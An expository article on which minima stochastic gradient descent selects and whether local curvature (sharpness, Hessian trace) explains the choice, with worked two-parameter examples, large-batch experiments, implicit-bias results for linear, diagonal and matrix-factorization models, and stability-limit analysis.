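# Which minima stochastic gradient descent selects, and whether local curvature explains the choice

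## What does it mean to say that SGD prefers some minima?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. Large networks have more parameters than the examples can determine, so many different settings fit the examples equally well. These settings can give very different answers on new data. SGD reaches only some of them, and those usually do well on new data, even though its update rule uses only the training examples. Researchers disagree about why. A popular explanation is that SGD ends in wide, flat valleys of the loss, which measures error on the examples, and that networks from flat valleys do better on new data.

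SGD prefers a minimum if runs from ordinary starting points end there more often than at other minima that fit the data just as well. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias or implicit regularization. In the lecture slides *Implicit Regularization and Bayesian Inference*, Grosse (2022) contrasts it with explicit regularization, where the user adds a penalty to the loss, for example on large parameter values.

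### Loss, steps and batches

Let θ stand for the whole list of parameters. For each training example i, a loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how far the network's answer lies from the target, for instance as half the squared difference. The training loss is the average over all n examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(θ)

The test loss is the same kind of average over examples not used in training, and a network generalizes well if its test loss is low. A minimum is a parameter setting from which no small change lowers the training loss. Most of the minima discussed here fit the training data as well as possible.

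The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss in each parameter. Full-batch gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. Each such step requires a pass through the entire training set, which is expensive. SGD instead draws a random batch of B examples and uses their average gradient:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ), summing over the examples i in the batch

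On average, the batch gradient equals the full gradient. The gradient noise is the difference between the two for a given batch. Wu (2025), in *Implicit Bias/Regularization I*, writes SGD as full-batch descent plus a noise term that shrinks like 1/√B, where B is the batch size, and whose size and direction depend on the current parameters. When the batch holds the whole training set, the noise is zero.

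A loss with only two parameters, which Wu also uses, is small enough to check by hand. Take a "network" that multiplies its input x by u and then by v, and one training example with input 1 and target 1. The loss is

L(u,v) = ½(uv − 1)²

and its gradient is (v(uv − 1), u(uv − 1)). At the point (2, 1) the product is 2, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 2). A full-batch step with η = 0.1 leads to (1.9, 0.8), where the product is 1.52 and the loss about 0.135.

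A single example gives no gradient noise, so we now use two, both with input 1, with targets 0.5 and 1.5. The average loss is then ½(uv − 1)² + ⅛, so the minima stay where they were. An SGD step with B = 1 from (2, 1) now goes to (1.85, 0.7) if the batch contains the target 0.5, and to (1.95, 0.9) if it contains the target 1.5. The average of these two points is (1.9, 0.8), which is where a full-batch step goes.

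### Why there are so many minima

The loss ½(uv − 1)² is zero at every point on the curve uv = 1, including (1, 1), (3, 1/3) and (100, 0.01). Every point on the curve gives the same function of x.

Large networks have the same feature on a much bigger scale. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that a network with n parameters and d training examples, where n is larger than d, generically has an (n − d)-dimensional set of zero-loss settings, provided it can reach zero loss. The theorem assumes squared error and smooth activation functions, and it may require an arbitrarily small change to the data. Fitting one example exactly imposes one equation on the parameters, and each equation removes one dimension, so d equations leave n − d dimensions. The two-parameter loss has n = 2 and d = 1, which gives the one-dimensional curve.

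Symmetry also creates more copies of each minimum, because swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. According to *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), one extra neuron in each layer is enough to join these copies into a single connected zero-loss set.

Most classifiers are trained with the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a low probability on the correct class. This loss can approach zero but never reach it, so in experiments that use it, "minimum" in practice means the point where the loss had almost stopped falling.

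### Networks can fit random labels

The multiplicity of minima can do harm, because a network can fit its training data without finding the real pattern in it. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and replaced all the training labels with random ones. They then ran SGD on several standard networks without changing its settings.

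A version of the Inception image classifier with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on its randomly labeled training images. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives. When trained on the true labels, with no explicit regularization, the same network reached 100% on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. A plain network with one hidden layer of 512 units fitted 99.34% of the random labels. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Training took only a small constant factor longer on random labels than on true ones.

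The networks' poor test accuracy after random labeling is expected, since those labels contain nothing to learn, but their near-zero training error is surprising. Classical theory explains good generalization by limits on what a class of models can fit. If the class is small, a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the networks were effectively a simple class, random labels would have left them with high training error.

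The same flexibility lets a network fit the true training labels and still do badly on test images. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any chosen outputs on n distinct inputs of dimension d. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, so about 123,000 weights are enough for a network to classify every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly. Such a network is at a minimum of the ordinary training loss, but SGD does not end there, even without explicit regularization. The Inception network kept most of its test accuracy when trained without any. Something in the combination of data, architecture, starting point and algorithm must make the difference, but the experiment does not show what.

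### Measuring curvature at a minimum

Curvature is the candidate that has attracted the most attention. At a minimum θ* the gradient is zero, so for a small displacement ε the change in the loss comes from second derivatives:

L(θ* + ε) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ εᵀHε

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue λ. Moving a distance r from the minimum along an eigenvector raises the loss by about ½λr².

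Sharpness here means the largest eigenvalue of H. The largest rise in the loss from a displacement of small length ρ is about ½ρ² times the sharpness. The Hessian trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. If every parameter receives independent Gaussian noise with variance ρ², the loss rises on average by about ½ρ² times the trace. A minimum is called flat when the measure in use is low and sharp when it is high.

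Flatness in this sense depends on how steep the loss is in the few directions in which it rises. Every minimum of a large network is flat in some directions and not others, so that property cannot distinguish one minimum from another. Under the conditions of Cooper's theorem, the Hessian at a zero-loss point has exactly d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero ones.

At a minimum of ½(uv − 1)², the Hessian has diagonal entries v² and u² and off-diagonal entries 1. Its determinant is u²v² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is 0, in the direction along the curve uv = 1. The other eigenvalue therefore equals the trace, u² + v², so sharpness and trace are equal in this example.

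The model multiplies its input by 1 at both (1, 1) and (3, 1/3), but the sharpness is 2 at the first point and 9 + 1/9, or about 9.11, at the second. Moving a distance of 0.1 in the steepest direction raises the loss to 0.011 at (1, 1) and to 0.046 at (3, 1/3). The quadratic formula gives 0.010 and 0.046.

### Where the idea came from

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as "a large connected region in weight-space where the error ...". They preferred flat minima because the weights there take fewer bits to describe. Each extra bit halves the interval that contains a weight. Weights at a sharp minimum need many bits because small errors in them spoil the output, whereas rough values are enough at a flat minimum. The principle of minimum description length favors models that take few bits to describe because simple models are thought to overfit less.

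They turned this into an algorithm. Around each weight setting they imagined a box within which the output hardly changes, and they added a penalty to the training error that favors boxes of large volume. One test was to sort 200 noisy points into two classes, where no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum error, while ten trained with the new penalty from the same starting weights ended 0 to 0.25 points above it.

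Their notion of flatness differs from low sharpness. If we apply the box construction to uv = 1 and allow the output to change by at most δ, the box extends δ/(2|v|) either way in u and δ/(2|u|) either way in v. Its area is therefore δ²/|uv|, which is δ² at every minimum. By this measure (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) are equally flat, although the second is more than four times as sharp.

The idea that ordinary training finds flat minima by itself, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not propose, became prominent with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016). Practitioners wanted large batches because many processors can share the work of one step, but they had noticed that large batches gave worse test results. Keskar and colleagues compared batches of 256 examples with batches of 10% of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They trained six networks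 from five random starts each until the loss stopped improving. They used Adam, a relative of SGD that adapts the step for each parameter, and reported similar large-batch results with SGD and two other methods.

Hessian eigenvalues required too much computation, so they searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss and recorded the increase in loss as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution. The table shows the average percentages for the larger of two box sizes.

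| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch 256 | Test accuracy, batch 10% | Box sharpness, batch 256 | Box sharpness, batch 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
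| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Training accuracy was above 98% for both batch sizes in all six cases. Large batches gave lower test accuracy in every case, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points, and a box measure 9 to over 200 times higher. Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise of small batches pushes the parameters out of sharp valleys until they reach one flat enough to stay in. In support, they noted that small-batch runs ended 3 to 10 times as far from the starting point as large-batch runs. They also started large-batch runs from points along a small-batch run. Starting from the first few epochs (passes through the training data) did not help, but starting later led to flatter solutions with better test accuracy.

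Later work narrowed the accuracy gap between small-batch and large-batch training. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, trained a 44-layer network on CIFAR-10 and saw its accuracy on held-out images fall from 92.83% to 86.10% when the batch grew from 128 to 4,096. A larger step size raised the large-batch accuracy to 89.30%, computing the network's internal normalization statistics on small sub-batches raised it to 90.50%, and training for as many updates as the small-batch run raised it to 93.07%. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, trained 168,160 models, tuned the settings separately for each batch size, and found no evidence that larger batches hurt performance on held-out data.

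Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, ran careful sweeps and still found very large batches clearly worse on some popular models, even with equal numbers of steps and a lower training loss. But Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, reached 95.68% on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch, comparable to a strong SGD baseline. They needed many more steps, gradient clipping (a cap on the length of the gradient) and an explicit penalty. It seems that small batches often help, that tuning and the number of updates account for much of the difference, and that other methods can sometimes replace the noise.

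### Two claims, not one

Keskar and colleagues combined two claims in one explanation. Much of the later literature, including Wu's lecture, treats these claims as a single "flat minima hypothesis", but they need separate names.

According to the selection claim, the curvature of the loss at a minimum, together with the step size η and batch size, determines whether SGD ends there. We can test this claim without test data because it concerns only the algorithm and the training loss. Part of it is well established, since full-batch gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η.

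Under the generalization claim, the curvature at a minimum determines how well the resulting network does on new data. The claim applies to any trained network, whether or not SGD produced it.

Curvature can affect which minimum training reaches without affecting test results, and the choice of minimum can affect test results even when curvature plays no part in it. On the curve uv = 1, a step size of 0.5 puts the limit 2/η at 4, so full-batch gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (3, 1/3). This makes no difference to test results, because the two points compute the same function. Zhang and colleagues point out that all the minima of a linear model have the same Hessian, so curvature does not explain why SGD started from zero ends at one particular minimum, or why other minima of the same loss can do far worse on test data.

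The large-batch experiments support the selection claim more directly than the generalization claim. Changing the batch size changed both sharpness and test accuracy. This could be because sharpness reduces accuracy, or because gradient noise improves accuracy in some other way and lowers sharpness as a side effect. Distinguishing these explanations requires varying something other than the batch size.

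In an appendix, Keskar and colleagues added randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images to the training data. The large-batch version of the deep CIFAR-10 network then reached 90.26% test accuracy, against 89.82% for the small-batch version. The large-batch solution still had a box sharpness of 468.65, compared with 8.68 for the small-batch solutions in the main experiment.

In more recent measurements, too, the link between sharpness and test performance depends on what varies between runs. Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, found on two networks that sharpness tracked the gap between training and test performance as the batch size changed. Comparisons across optimizers are harder to interpret, because the plain Hessian measures depend on the coordinates used for the parameters. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reproduced the batch-size effect on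 a fixed data set, but found the opposite relation when it varied the amount of training data. Larger data sets led to sharper minima and better test accuracy.

Evidence that flat minima generalize better also does not show that SGD selects them. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's flat networks did better than their rivals on the noisy classification task, but reaching them required a special penalty. Ordinary gradient descent reached different weights from the same starting point.

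## Which minimum does gradient descent reach with tiny steps and no noise?

Full-batch gradient descent has no gradient noise, and as the step size η shrinks, the stability limit 2/η rises until no minimum is too sharp to settle at. If training still favors some minima, the cause must be the starting point and the path gradient descent takes from it. Theorists study this case through gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, in which the parameters move continuously according to dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

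### Least squares, where every minimum is equally flat

Take a linear model with two weights and one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. The loss is

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)²

The minima form the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, which includes (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). The Hessian is the same everywhere, with eigenvalues 5 and 0, so all the minima are equally flat.

The gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times the vector (1, 2), so every step from (0, 0) goes along (1, 2) and the weights keep the form (a, 2a). Only one point of that form is a minimum, since a + 4a = 5 gives a = 1. With η = 0.1, the first two steps lead to (0.5, 1) and (0.75, 1.5), and each step halves the remaining error. The end point (1, 2) has length √5, about 2.24, and is the shortest weight vector on the line of minima w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

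Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues give the general argument in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018). For a linear model, the gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the total displacement from the starting point is too. Any two minima that fit the data exactly differ by a vector perpendicular to every input. By Pythagoras, training therefore reaches the minimum closest to the start. From zero, this is the minimum with the smallest Euclidean norm. From (3, 0) in the example, it is (3.4, 0.8).

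The gradient on a random batch is also a weighted sum of inputs, so the proof covers SGD with any batch size and any sequence of step sizes, as long as the run converges to a minimum. If training starts from zero, the proof also covers momentum. Curvature limits the step size, since full-batch descent in the example needs η below 2/5 to converge. But it cannot influence which minimum a convergent run reaches, because the curvature is the same at every minimum.

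The result holds for gradient descent but not for every optimizer. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix that depends on the current parameters. Gunasekar and colleagues ran one version of it on a single example with input (1, 2) and found that different step sizes led to different minima.

A small norm does not guarantee a low test error either. Zhang and colleagues computed minimum-norm solutions for the MNIST digits. The solution for the raw images had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. Minimizing the norm selects one solution for a given set of input features, but the norm is a poor way to compare solutions that use different features.

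### A quantity that stays fixed along the path

In the running example ½(uv − 1)², curvature does vary along the set of minima, so it could in principle affect the choice. Under gradient flow the two parameters change according to

du/dt = −v(uv − 1), dv/dt = −u(uv − 1)

Both u² and v² therefore change at the rate −2uv(uv − 1), so their difference u² − v² keeps its starting value, c.

This fixes the curvature at the end. At a minimum the sharpness is u² + v², and since uv = 1,

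(u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v² = c² + 4

so the flow ends at sharpness √(c² + 4). A start at (2, 0) has c = 4 and ends at sharpness 4.47, near (2.06, 0.49). A start at (0.1, 0) has c = 0.01 and ends at sharpness 2.00, near (1, 1). The only exceptions are starts with v = −u, from which the flow runs into the origin, where the gradient is zero but the loss is ½.

Small starting weights lead almost to the flattest minimum on the curve uv = 1, where the sharpness is 2. This happens because small weights make c small, and on this curve a small c means a flat minimum. Flatness itself has no effect on the dynamics. For least squares, the flow reaches the minimum closest to its starting point, but here that is only approximately true. The minimum closest to (2, 0) is about (2.11, 0.47), and the flow from (2, 0) ends slightly away from it.

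Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that real networks with linear or ReLU activation functions have conserved quantities of the same kind. (ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero.) For each hidden neuron, let a be the vector of incoming weights and b the vector of outgoing weights. Multiplying a by a positive number and dividing b by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. The loss L therefore doesn't change either, so a·∇ₐL = b·∇ᵦL, where ∇ₐL and ∇ᵦL are the gradients with respect to a and b. Under gradient flow, |a|² and |b|² change at rates −2a·∇ₐL and −2b·∇ᵦL, which are equal, so |a|² − |b|² stays constant.

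Summing over the neurons in a layer gives a similar law for whole layers, which Du and colleagues extended to convolutional networks. If all the weights start small, the layers stay balanced in size throughout training. *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues, 2023) uses the version for the loss ½(w₁w₂…w_D − 1)², where the difference between any two squared weights stays constant. The law holds only approximately for other activation functions, and *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives the correction term.

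In a large network these conservation laws determine much less than in the two-parameter example. According to *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023), linear and ReLU networks have no independent conserved quantities beyond those already known. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 512 units has 512 of them, one per unit, but more than a million weights when its inputs are CIFAR-10 images. The starting point still determines where the flow ends, but the conserved quantities alone are not enough to identify that point.

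### Classification, where the minimum lies at infinity

Unlike the squared loss, the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) has no minimum at finite weights when a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly. With labels y = ±1, the loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). Once w classifies every example correctly, doubling w lowers the loss further, so the weights grow forever. The predicted class depends only on the direction of w, so the question is which separating direction training approaches.

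Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it approaches the direction with the largest margin. The margin is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training example. A support vector machine computes the same classifier by maximizing the margin explicitly. The weights after t steps have the form

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

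where ŵ is the shortest vector with y w·x ≥ 1 on every example, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The result holds for any starting point and for any fixed step size below a limit set by the data and the loss.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. An example with score m = y w·x contributes to the gradient with a weight of about exp(−m), so as w grows, the examples closest to the boundary increasingly dominate the gradient. The direction of w therefore becomes a positive combination of those examples, a property that characterizes the maximum-margin classifier.

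Gradient descent approaches its final direction very slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance to that direction falls only like 1/log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss drops by a factor of about a thousand, while the error in direction only halves. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why continued training can improve test results long after the training error has reached zero.

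Curvature at the end point cannot explain this preference, because the second derivatives of the logistic loss vanish as the scores grow, so the loss becomes perfectly flat along every separating direction. The choice of algorithm does affect the result. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) recounts that Adam's limit depends on a small constant added to the update for numerical stability. With a fixed positive constant, Adam approaches the ordinary maximum margin, while without it, Adam approaches the maximum margin with w measured by its largest entry instead of its length.

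If the maximum-margin direction takes millions of steps to reach, it matters little unless training gets close to it before stopping. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) studies the early phase, again with small steps. In its simulations, the direction of w moved most of the way toward the maximum-margin direction long before the length of w stopped growing noticeably. Bao also proved upper and lower bounds of the same form on the time needed to reach a given alignment with that direction.

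These guarantees cover only weak alignment. With inputs scaled to length at most 1 and a margin of γ, the proof shows w reaching a cosine of about γ with the maximum-margin direction, or √γ for favorable data. For γ = 0.1, even the favorable case gives a cosine of only 0.32, or an angle of about 72 degrees. Alignment was stronger in the simulations, and Bao leaves the gap between proof and simulation as an open question.

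### Diagonal networks and the size of the starting weights

The starting point has no lasting effect in logistic regression, but it generally matters in networks trained with the squared loss. An exact formula describes its effect in diagonal linear networks. These are linear models in which each regression weight is a product of trained parameters, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, or equivalently wᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ², which factors into (aᵢ + bᵢ)(aᵢ − bᵢ). They can represent exactly the same functions as ordinary linear regression.

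Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, started every aᵢ and bᵢ at the same value α, so that all the regression weights began at zero. They proved that if gradient flow fits the data, it ends at the solution that minimizes

Q(w) = α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4. A large α makes z small, so Q is nearly proportional to the sum of squared weights, and the flow ends at the minimum-ℓ2 solution, as gradient descent on ordinary least squares does when it starts from zero. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|. As α goes to zero, minimizing Q therefore approaches minimizing the sum of absolute weights, the ℓ1 norm, which favors sparse solutions, where most weights are zero.

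The example with input (1, 2) and target 5 shows how this happens. The gradient of the loss with respect to aᵢ is proportional to aᵢ itself, so the parameters grow or shrink exponentially:

wᵢ = α²(exp(2xᵢs) − exp(−2xᵢs))

Here xᵢ is the input and s is a number that increases during training. When α is small, s must become large before the model fits the target. By then w₂, whose input is twice as large, has grown in proportion to the square of w₁ and produces nearly all of the model's output. The table gives the end points and the sharpness of the loss with respect to the parameters aᵢ and bᵢ.

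| Starting value α | Final w₁ | Final w₂ | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | 54 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.42 | 39.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.49 | 39.9 |

The limit for small α is (0, 2.5), which has the smallest ℓ1 norm on the line, 2.5 against 3 for (1, 2). It is not the flattest minimum, because the network can also represent (5, 0), where the sharpness can be as low as 20, half the value that the flow reaches from tiny weights. Small starting weights did lead to the flattest minimum for the loss ½(uv − 1)², but that result was specific to that example.

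The two kinds of solution can perform very differently on new data. Woodworth and colleagues considered regression with d random inputs, of which only r affect the target. To generalize well, the ℓ1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples, while the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d. Between those sample sizes, both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but only the run from small weights learns the right function.

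The point where all parameters equal zero is a saddle point, though, so a run that starts with very small weights is slow to leave it. With products of two parameters, α may have to be exponentially small before gradient descent comes close to the ℓ1 solution, while with products of three or more a polynomially small α is enough. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why depth is useful. In their experiments with nonlinear networks, standard starting weights lay near the boundary between the two regimes.

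They also found that the flow does not always end at the minimum nearest its start in parameter space. The two have the same limits for very small and very large α, but the nearest minimum gets close to the ℓ1 solution once α is polynomially small, whereas the flow may need an exponentially small α. Distance from the start is therefore only a rough guide to the end point when the model multiplies its parameters together. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends the analysis for vanishing starting weights to deep and more general two-layer versions, where the flow minimizes a modified ℓ1 norm. Gradient noise also shifts the end point in these networks, as described in the section on small batches.

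### Matrix factorization and low rank

Matrix factorization replaces each scalar product with a product of matrices. A common test is matrix completion, where the model is trained on some entries of an unknown matrix and must predict the rest. Its prediction is W = W₂W₁, where both factors are trained and the rank of W is not limited. Many matrices fit the observed entries, but gradient descent from small weights tends to find one of low rank, which is often the unknown matrix itself.

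Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent with small steps and small starting weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Minimizing this norm favors low rank, just as minimizing the ℓ1 norm favors sparsity. Arora and colleagues later conjectured that no norm can describe which solution gradient descent finds.

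Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, settled the question with a 2×2 matrix. Its off-diagonal entries are 1, its lower right entry is 0, and its upper left entry, x, is missing. Every standard matrix norm built from the singular values, including the nuclear norm, is smallest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1. As |x| grows, the larger singular value grows and the smaller one shrinks toward zero, so the matrix approaches rank 1. A method that minimizes a norm must therefore keep x bounded, while one that minimizes rank must send it to infinity.

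The proof uses the determinant of W, which is x·0 − 1·1 = −1 for every exact solution. If the factors start balanced, which is nearly true of ordinary small random weights, the determinant cannot change sign under gradient flow. A random start gives a positive determinant half the time. From such a start, the product of the diagonal entries must stay above the product of the off-diagonal entries. As W fits the three known entries, the off-diagonal product approaches 1 and the lower right entry approaches 0, which forces |x| to infinity. When the loss is down to 0.0001, |x| exceeds 68.

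All norms therefore grow without bound while the distance to a rank-1 matrix goes to zero. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss reaches zero for one special initialization with two factors, and in their experiments it did so more generally. If the lower right entry is small but nonzero, x stays finite, though the nuclear norm can still end up far above its minimum.

This counterexample shows that minimizing a norm can't explain every case, though it may explain common ones. In the matrix completion experiments of Woodworth and colleagues, a small enough starting scale nearly minimized the nuclear norm and recovered the hidden matrix. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that low-rank recovery is provable under suitable conditions on the measurements, even though the general conjecture is false. With enough well-spread observations, the matrix of smallest nuclear norm usually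 has low rank too, so minimizing the norm and minimizing the rank give the same answer. They give different answers in the 2×2 problem, where gradient flow favors low rank.

The same problem tests the idea that training moves toward flat regions. With two balanced factors, the Hessian trace at a solution is about 2|x| when |x| is large, so the flow moves into sharper regions as the loss falls.

### Steps of ordinary size

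Except for those on linear models, these results assume steps far smaller than those used in practice. Even a modest step breaks the conservation law in the running example, where the first full-batch step in the previous section, from (2, 1) to (1.9, 0.8) with η = 0.1, changes u² − v² from 3 to 2.97. Du and colleagues showed that two matrix factors stay nearly balanced under gradient descent, but their general proof needs a step size that shrinks over time.

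If gradient flow leads to a sharp minimum, a larger step size can keep gradient descent from settling there. From (2, 0) the flow ends at sharpness 4.47, where gradient descent can settle only if η is below 2/4.47, or about 0.45. In the 2×2 completion problem the sharpness has no upper bound, so gradient descent can't follow the flow indefinitely at any fixed step size. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) compared runs from the same starting weights on small image classifiers. Up to a critical step size, gradient descent ended with almost the same sharpness and parameter norm as gradient flow. This critical step size was about 2 divided by the highest sharpness on the flow's path. Above it, the sharpness fell and the norm rose.

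## What does a larger step size change?

Unlike gradient flow, gradient descent at the step sizes practitioners use cannot settle at minima that are too sharp, and it gradually changes quantities that gradient flow conserves. Both effects appear in full-batch training, which has no gradient noise.

### The stability limit

Near a minimum, the gradient is approximately the Hessian H times the displacement ε from the minimum. One full-batch step therefore turns ε into ε − ηHε. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the step multiplies the displacement by

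1 − ηλ

When ηλ lies between 0 and 1, the displacement shrinks and keeps its sign. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it on the other side. Above 2, each step lands farther away on the other side. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at a minimum whose sharpness is below 2/η. Directions with eigenvalue 0 run along the set of minima, and displacements along them neither grow nor shrink.

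On the curve uv = 1 with η = 0.5, each step multiplies a small displacement in the steepest direction by approximately 0 at (1, 1) and −3.56 at (3, 1/3). A displacement of 0.001 from (3, 1/3) grows to 0.0036 after one step and 0.013 after two. A run can still end at such a minimum by accident, for example if one step lands exactly on it. Gonon, Mușat and colleagues (2026), in *minimal sharpness and l2 norm at stable learning rates*, point out that for this loss almost no combination of starting point and step size leads to this.

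The limit rules out some minima but does not determine which of the others SGD selects. At η = 0.6, the limit is 3.33, and every minimum with u between 0.58 and 1.73 satisfies it.

### The errors along the way decide among the rest

The running example has an exact formula for what a step does to u² − v², the quantity that gradient flow conserves. Let r = uv − 1 be the error. A step sends u to u − ηvr and v to v − ηur, and the new squares are

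u² − 2ηuvr + η²v²r² and v² − 2ηuvr + η²u²r²

The middle terms cancel in the difference, so one step multiplies u² − v² by

1 − η²r²

*Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) proves the same identity for any loss that depends only on the product uv, with the derivative of the loss in place of r. The factor contains r², so the effects of positive and negative errors do not cancel. Whenever η|r| is below √2, a step brings u² − v² closer to zero. The sharpness at a minimum is √((u² − v²)² + 4), so the step also lowers the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would then reach. Kreisler and colleagues proved a similar result for products of more than two weights.

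Gradient flow from (2, 0) keeps u² − v² at 4 and ends at sharpness 4.47. With η = 0.1, the errors are −1, −0.6, −0.36, −0.21 and so on, and the corresponding factors are 0.990, 0.996, 0.999 and closer still to 1. The difference u² − v² ends at 3.94 and the sharpness at 4.42, so the run has barely left the path of the flow. With η = 0.6, the errors are much larger:

| Steps taken | u | v | Error r | u² − v² | Loss |
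|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 2.56 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.99 | −0.48 | −1.48 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.40 | −0.77 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.66 | −0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.89 | −0.15 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The run settles near (1.03, 0.97) at a sharpness of about 2.00, far below the limit of 3.33. Stability did not require a sharpness this low, because u² − v² is 2.56 after the first step, and the minimum with that difference has sharpness 3.25, already below the limit. The large errors at the next two steps reduce the difference to 0.16, and it stops changing once the error is gone.

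Gonon and colleagues ran gradient descent from a grid of starting points within distance 3 of the origin. The median final sharpness stayed near 2 at every step size they tested. When the step size η was below 0.9, almost no runs spent their late steps close to the stability limit. As η approached 1, nearly all of them did, because even the flattest minimum is then at the limit.

The squared loss of a single product is a special case, however. According to Gan, runs on it end well below 2/η, whereas many other losses lead to a final sharpness just under 2/η. Write the loss as l(z) with z = uv. If 3(l‴)² − l″l⁗ is positive at the minimum, and the run starts near a minimum slightly sharper than 2/η, then for small η the final sharpness is approximately

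2/η − 3(l″)⁴η / (3(l‴)² − l″l⁗)

The theorem does not apply to the squared loss, because the expression in the denominator is zero. For (u²v² − 1)², which mimics a deeper network with shared weights, the formula gives 2/η − 8η. With η = 0.01, the run ends at about 199.92, just below the limit of 200. Two losses with the same curve of minima can therefore respond differently to the same step size.

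### In neural networks, sharpness rises to the limit

Full-batch training of neural networks also usually ends with a sharpness close to 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With squared loss and the small step size 2/600, the sharpness rose for almost the whole run but stayed below the limit of 2/η = 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

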